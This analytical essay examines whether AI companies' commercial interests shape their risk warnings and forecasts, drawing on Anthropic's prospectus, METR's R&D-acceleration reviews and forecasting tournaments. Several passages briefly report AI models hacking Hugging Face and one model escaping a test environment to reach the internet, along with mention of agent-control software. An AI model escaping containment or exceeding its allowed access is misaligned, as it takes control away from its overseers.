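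The same law makes the warnings about the future less informative. A company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk, but hardly anyone sues over a warning that didn't come true. A detailed warning also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that optimistic statements misled them. Lawyers therefore list risks they consider likely alongside risks they consider remote, and readers can't tell which is which. By October, Anthropic's head of alignment had publicly estimated the probability of extinction, so leaving it out would have been legally dangerous whatever the company's executives believed. State of AI's successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding anything, because an honest company's lawyers would have written much the same.

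A prospectus also covers only harm that could cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared the filing's risk factors with his own register of AI harms. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned workers losing their skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about risks to everyone else.

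Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". That gives its executives a reason to say less now that the company is public, but so far Amodei hasn't. Eleven days after trading began, he published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

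Some critics attribute developers' behavior to ideology rather than money. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, argues that the real danger comes from agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building them with almost no effect on revenue, but don't because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that rivals will win if it fails. If Anthropic believes that, it has both ideological and commercial reasons to act the same way, and we can't tell from its behavior which are responsible.

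### What the leaders sell

If a company's business determined its leader's view of the danger, the two should match across companies. The table compares them for four leaders.

| Leader | Public view of the danger | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Serious risk of catastrophe; the industry should slow down | Claude, largely to businesses |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence needs limits so that people stay in control | ChatGPT, Codex and access to its models |
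| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | The threat is real, and Anthropic's way of training Claude makes it worse | Software, computing power, its own models and other developers' |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No chance of the world ending by 2030 | Chips and, since September 2026, safety software for agents |

Huang's views seem to match his interests best, since he sells more chips if AI grows quickly under few restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Newport, who doesn't sell chips, also doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent. So a person can reach Huang's conclusion without his financial interest, just as the academics in Alexander's survey reached Hubinger's conclusion.

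On September 10 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told investors that the security industry was talking about danger because it had products to launch. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Eighteen days later Nvidia launched a platform for keeping AI agents under control, and one of its vice presidents said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking the AI company Hugging Face that summer. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) notes that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips.

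Nvidia therefore gains from some kinds of fear. A critic can still argue that its statements match its interests, because fear of misbehaving agents helps sell its software while fear of extinction invites limits on its customers. That is plausible, but the critic should have to draw this distinction before the launch.

Amodei's warnings suit Anthropic, which markets itself as trustworthy, but the slowdown he calls for would delay its products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. But the 25% he gave Axios in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*), which doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

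Commercial interest doesn't easily explain the warnings of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief. He published an essay accusing Anthropic of training Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights, which he thinks could make AI impossible to control (Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*). Microsoft resells Claude, which gave him a reason to keep quiet, but it also builds competing models, which gave him a reason to criticize Claude. He has also asked all the leading developers to tell third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), which would bind Microsoft too. His general worry about AI predates his job at Microsoft, since he signed the 2023 statement on extinction while running a start-up, Inflection AI.

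Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought such fears were absurd, although Meta was building the same kind of model. So building frontier models doesn't determine how dangerous a company's scientists and executives think the models are.

Altman's position has moved the most, though OpenAI's products stayed broadly the same. In 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". On November 30, 2026, he called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can get. The products can't explain these reversals, but other circumstances changed too. Washington had become hostile to regulation by 2025. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, and a trailing company may gain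 if everyone slows down. OpenAI had also paused training in September after one of its models escaped from a restricted test environment and reached the internet, an incident that might well make an honest person more worried.

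## How well developers judge their own models and speed

How dangerous AI becomes depends partly on how fast it improves, and frontier developers have more data about that than anyone else. They can measure how much code their models write and test a model months before the public sees it. But they can still misjudge their own progress without anyone lying, because their employees aren't typical users, the easiest things to count may not matter most, and people don't like telling their bosses that something isn't working.

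### What a company can miss

Employees of a frontier developer use unreleased models, often with far more computing power than a customer would pay for. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. He expected most of the industry to see similar figures in the coming months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). But Cherny's team builds the tool, so it presumably began by fixing the problems that slowed its own work. An engineer at a bank, working on thirty-year-old software that few people understand, may get much less from the tool.

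Code is also easier to count than useful work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared version that colleagues use in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

Even if all the AI's code is good, writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose she spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI takes over 90% of the writing. She saves 36 hours, so she is 100/64 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. If she then spends ten hours checking the AI's code, she is only 100/74 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

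These invented numbers apply only if she does the same work as before. When code becomes easier to write, engineers also write programs they would once have skipped, and some of those are valuable. In July 2026 METR published an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

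Leaders may also never hear about a weakness that their staff know well. The best-studied case is Nokia, the Finnish company that led the world in mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on interviews with 76 managers, engineers and outside experts about Nokia's decline between 2005 and 2010.

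Nokia's smartphones ran on Symbian, an operating system much weaker than Apple's. Top managers feared Apple and their own shareholders, so they demanded new phones quickly without telling middle managers how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom were known for losing their tempers, so they kept quiet about problems and gave optimistic reports. One middle manager described a colleague who wouldn't challenge a decision because he had a family and small children. As a result, the top managers overestimated Nokia's software and invested too little in replacing it.

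Vuori and Huy interviewed Nokia's managers after the company's decline, when middle managers had a reason to blame frightening bosses and top managers had a reason to say that nobody had told them. Nokia's leaders could also have learned a good deal by using an iPhone for a week. Leaders at an AI company could likewise learn a good deal by trying the new model, as anyone there can, but employees could more easily hide how little the model helps them.

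### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He presented this only as a possibility, though people often repeat it as a firm prediction.

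The six months ended in September 2025. That month Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was doing so on many teams, but "not uniformly".

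Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects these remarks and concludes that the prediction was probably false, even if it applied only to Anthropic. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check its figures. It estimated that in October 2025 AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts are also counted.

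One company can produce all of these figures in the same week. Suppose ten teams each merge 10,000 lines, and AI writes 90% of the code on three teams and 33% on the other seven:

- merged code: (3 × 90 + 7 × 33)/10 ≈ 50%
- merged code plus 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI: (50,000 + 400,000)/500,000 = 90%

The result changes even more if the forecast covers programmers outside Anthropic. The table combines Redwood's estimate with figures Nolan collected in January 2026.

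| Code counted | Date of figure | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines across Anthropic (Redwood's estimate) | October 2025 | about 50% |
| All of Anthropic (company spokesperson) | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
| Claude Code's own code | January 2026 | about 90% |
| Boris Cherny's code | January 2026 | 100% |
| Microsoft (its chief executive) | April 2025 | about 30% |
| Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, United States | January 2026 | about 29% |

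Microsoft's figure dates from a month after Amodei spoke, so it shows where a large software company stood near the start of the six months, not at the end. The GitHub figure comes from a study in *Science* and covers code written before the study was published. Still, the forecast was clearly wrong about the industry as a whole. Even inside Anthropic, people disagreed on the number. Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the whole company's code in the same month that the spokesperson said 70% to 90%.

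Amodei's forecast seems to have been several months too early for Anthropic's merged code. Redwood thought the company would probably reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to 15 months after he spoke. The range the spokesperson gave after ten months is consistent with that estimate but too wide to confirm it.

A forecast that is a few months early is weak evidence of distortion. His defense of it is better evidence, because by then Anthropic could have counted. Redwood pointed out that he had an incentive to suggest that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing fast. It suspected that he had only a vague sense of the figure, which would explain a range as loose as "70, 80, 90%". He had also never said what to count, which made it easy to build the kind of case that Kunda thought motivated reasoning requires.

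### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers with nothing to sell also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks, in large open-source projects that they knew well. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared the time the tasks took with what the programmers expected and what they believed afterward. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to:

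- expected time with AI: 76 minutes
- time they believed it had taken on average, when asked after the study: 80 minutes
- measured time: 119 minutes

The slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. But even after doing the work, the programmers thought AI had clearly sped them up, when it had probably slowed them down. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected an even larger speedup. So people can overestimate how much AI helps even if they don't work for a company that sells it.

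The trial's result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result ruled out zero effect, but METR thought the true gain was larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted it. Such refusals became more common as the tools improved, which made the trial harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) directed readers to the new data.

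The gap between perceived and measured speed matters because companies still ask their staff how much AI helps. This gap is partly why METR (2026) gave little weight to the staff survey behind the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

In October 2026, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, where colleagues can normally see who chose what, so an engineer who got little from the company's own product may not have wanted to say so. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

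### How fast Anthropic improves its models

Those polls were a small part of an outside investigation. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

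Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which the company's models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

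When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

Inside knowledge mattered here, because someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this argument fails once the newer internal models are included. He adds that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying it was happening.

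But readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up. Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026) reports that METR also wasn't allowed to assess how Anthropic divided its research computing between making models more capable and making them safer.

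A twelvefold gain in people's own work and a twofold gain in the company's progress can both be right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total from two units to four, better methods must contribute three units, so methods have to improve three times as fast.

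Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so tripling that rate requires them to work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra's own range is about four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

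The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on how much the researchers' work matters compared with computing power. If their work counts for two thirds of discovery, they need to be only 3^1.5 ≈ 5 times as fast, but if it counts for one third, they need to be 3³ = 27 times as fast. Any poll result between 5 and 27 would have seemed to fit.

### Just under two

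It mattered to Anthropic whether the acceleration had reached a factor of two, because its safety policy sets a threshold there. A model crosses that threshold when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

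In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and it put the company on the more comfortable side of the threshold. In October 2025, Amodei had treated another uncertain figure the opposite way, saying that a forecast had come true based on a figure somewhere between 50% and 90%. Both choices suited the company at the time. They are only two examples, however, and Anthropic didn't deny the acceleration for long. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the company's share prospectus said that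 it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026)

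On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it can also suggest AI that builds them alone.

AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than before. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so that without AI the company would have made 20% less progress this year than last. If AI raises its output by 25%, the company makes as much progress as it did last year (0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0), and the index rises at its usual rate, as the October report found. On this reading, the company was comparing this year's progress with last year's, while Kavukcuoglu was comparing it with what would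 have happened without AI.

He may instead have meant that progress really had become faster, which would contradict the October report unless something had changed since. An updated index would show whether it had become faster, but more frequent releases wouldn't, because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. The two statements also had different purposes. A speaker benefits from describing fast progress in an interview about new products, while a finding of no speed-up reassures people who worry about losing control of AI.

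OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It records pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many pieces. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

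METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown, as METR explains in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), so something in OpenAI's pretraining had evidently improved. The record doesn't show that AI was responsible, and OpenAI itself said an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

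### Differences of measure and of judgment

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the groups measured different things. Anthropic's twelvefold figure measures how much faster employees feel they work, and its eightfold figure measures lines of code. OpenAI's sevenfold figure measures the fall in prediction error, and METR's twofold figure measures the rise in test scores. A model's prediction error can fall quickly while its test scores rise slowly, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is speeding up more than Anthropic.

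Google DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's accelerating one measure more similar things, so the contrast between them may reflect a real difference between the companies. It may also exist because each company built its own index and chose which models to include. An outsider could settle this by scoring both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on the same tests.

The main disagreement is about what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The earlier speed-up had other possible causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning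 models, which work through a problem before answering.

METR was at least confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. But its 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could get a better answer by giving some of its research teams only last year's models for a few months and comparing their results with other teams'. That would slow Anthropic down while it races its competitors, and METR's second trial suggests that many researchers would refuse.

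## Insiders' and outsiders' forecasts compared with results

A forecast with a date can be checked once the date passes, whereas developers can argue for years about how fast they are moving. Some of the best-known forecasts by AI leaders failed, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Unless people without a stake did better, such failures don't suggest that a developer's position distorted its judgment. Outsiders have also made large errors, mostly by expecting too little progress.

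### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

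Four of those questions were about tests of AI. Three involved MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

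| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so one such miss could be bad luck. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but they weren't independent. Language models got better at mathematics, exams and reading at the same time, so a single surprise could have caused all four.

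The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. A group that always expects fast progress will look knowledgeable whenever progress is fast, so the AI results alone don't show that the experts knew more.

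Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions like these, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

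Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. So even if insiders prove good at forecasting AI capabilities, that would be little reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

Knowing the technology did seem to help in a smaller experiment. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared several groups' forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, so forecasting test scores well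 didn't require a job at a frontier developer.

### The expert panel

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel surveys 339 experts, of whom policy specialists are the largest group, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer five or six questions about once a month, with prizes for accuracy.

The industry members' forecasts were much like the other experts', but the panel may be missing the insiders whose forecasts would have differed most. Employees of the leading AI developers were 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who took part. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave the participating insiders more weight. The results barely changed after this and other adjustments, but weighting can't recover the views of people who declined.

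On the corrected reading, the panel's best-known number, 23% for a scenario of rapid progress, is a forecast of a vote, so nobody can score it as a probability. The scenarios were also ambitious. Even the slowest assumed that AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so panelists who expected less had no scenario that matched their view.

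In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts' forecast of 14% was too low, and it looks almost five years off. But the section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, which is too few to show how large the error was. The forecast amounts to about two problems solved. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five of 15 by luck about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more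 likely.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

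Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened, so the ability already existed, but METR had not yet measured it. With private information from weeks of using the model, an Anthropic employee could probably have made a better forecast than most of the panel.

The panel's longer forecasts imply that progress will slow. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median superforecaster expected 2028 and the median expert 2030. Progress may slow, but outsiders have often expected a slowdown too soon.

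Superforecasters have been revising their views faster than the experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which cut the gap by about half.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute picked seven of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by the end of 2027. The median forecast was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

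By November 2026 AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. In September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains its system's proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and computer checks confirmed it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

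Panelists who gave low odds for 2027 may still score well, because the question depends on what the Clay Institute reports. The institute's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained that he gave only 2% for 2027 because, under these rules, someone would have had to propose the solution before the end of 2025. For 2030, when the rules mattered less, he gave 40%, twice the panel's median.

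On December 4, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but didn't recognize either solution under the prize rules. The panel's own wording asks for credible reports from the institute that AI has found a solution, which is looser than awarding a prize, so someone may have to decide whether a statement like this one counts. If it doesn't, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Brier scores would then be very different from those for a question about the proofs themselves:

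- a 10% forecast scores 0.01 on the official question and 0.81 on whether AI found a proof
- a 2% forecast scores 0.0004 on the official question and 0.96 on whether AI found a proof

Mayland knew which question he was answering, but a panelist who simply doubted that AI could do the mathematics would get a similarly excellent score for 2027.

The panelists' written reasons show that their disagreement was partly about whom to trust. Those who gave high odds often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and gave a timeline of a year to a year and a half. Most of those who gave low odds didn't mention him, and a few dismissed such statements from companies. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still "very far away" from contributing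 anything serious.

Hassabis was much closer to the truth. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, reportedly the one he had in mind, about two months after his deadline. But he had been talking about his own company's work, and a rival solved the problem first. Mayland said the biggest factor in his own forecast was deciding how seriously to take Hassabis.

Insiders have underestimated AI too. OpenAI set its system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems on September 1, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). But he said this after the success, when low expectations made the result more impressive. In 2025, OpenAI forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast is better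 evidence because OpenAI published it before the result and, as a company raising money, had good reason to sound more ambitious.

Forecasts on public sites weren't much closer than the panel's. Around November 2025, 230 people on Metaculus put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem at 38% (isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 2020). Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

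### Leaders' forecasts that have come due

Selective quotation can easily make AI leaders look foolish or prophetic, so the table below follows a rule. It covers forecasts with a deadline no later than the end of 2026 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or their companies made in 2024 or 2025. It leaves out repeats and statements that something "may" happen.

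Most of the entries come from Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, and from the list of leaders' claims in the panel's report. Neither has a forecast by Altman himself that was due in time for this comparison, so the table adds two of his statements. One is from his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The other is a goal he announced that October, for OpenAI to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. It isn't strictly a forecast, because he warned that the company might fail completely to meet it.

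| Who and when | Forecast | Source | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | Taylor | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Murphy and colleagues | About July 2026 | Miss, but OpenAI solved one in September |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Taylor | September 2025 | Miss for the industry |
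| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI work | Taylor | October 2026 | Probably a hit |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights will likely arrive | His essay | End of 2026 | Hit |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence "for sure", smarter than any human at anything | Taylor | End of 2026 | Not by early December |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated AI research intern (a goal) | His announcement | September 2026 | Unclear |
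| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | Taylor | End of 2026 | Hit, and too cautious |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Only Meta has the figures to check Zuckerberg's forecast, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that AI writes most of their code, so Meta is probably not far behind. Musk's second forecast has a few weeks left, but as recently as October, Google DeepMind needed people to help with most of its code changes.

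OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the hardest of these forecasts to judge. In September 2026 the company had as many as 10,000 AI agents working on mathematics at once, and after about 88 hours they solved a problem about fluids that no intern could. But an AI research intern would mainly run experiments on AI models, and the proof doesn't show that the system can do that. Without an agreed test, OpenAI's supporters and critics can reach opposite conclusions about whether it met the goal.

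Four of the eight forecasts in the table were wrong or look likely to be, and all four predicted too much too soon. One would expect this error if leaders' positions distorted their forecasts. However, two of the four are Musk's, and he had also predicted fully self-driving cars for years before he owned an AI developer, so his errors may come from a habit of overpredicting rather than from running an AI company. Excluding his forecasts leaves two misses, one of them by about two months.

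### Test results, products and the economy

Insiders' forecasts seem to be most accurate when they concern specific AI capabilities. Hassabis was off by about two months on a problem that the median panelist thought AI probably wouldn't solve before 2030. OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries was too low, but the panel had expected even less. Hassabis's company and OpenAI both had people working on mathematics and could see unreleased models improve, so private information should help most with forecasts like these.

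Inside knowledge helps less with broad claims about intelligence. Musk's two forecasts were also about what AI would be able to do, and they did badly. "Smarter than any single human" combines thousands of abilities, and someone who sees a model improve quickly at mathematics may assume it is improving as quickly at everything else.

Whether forecasts about products and their use come true depends on other people's decisions. Amodei could see how much code Claude wrote at Anthropic, but he had no special knowledge of how quickly banks or hospitals would adopt it. Zuckerberg forecast only how work would be done inside his own company, which is partly his decision, and his forecast probably came true.

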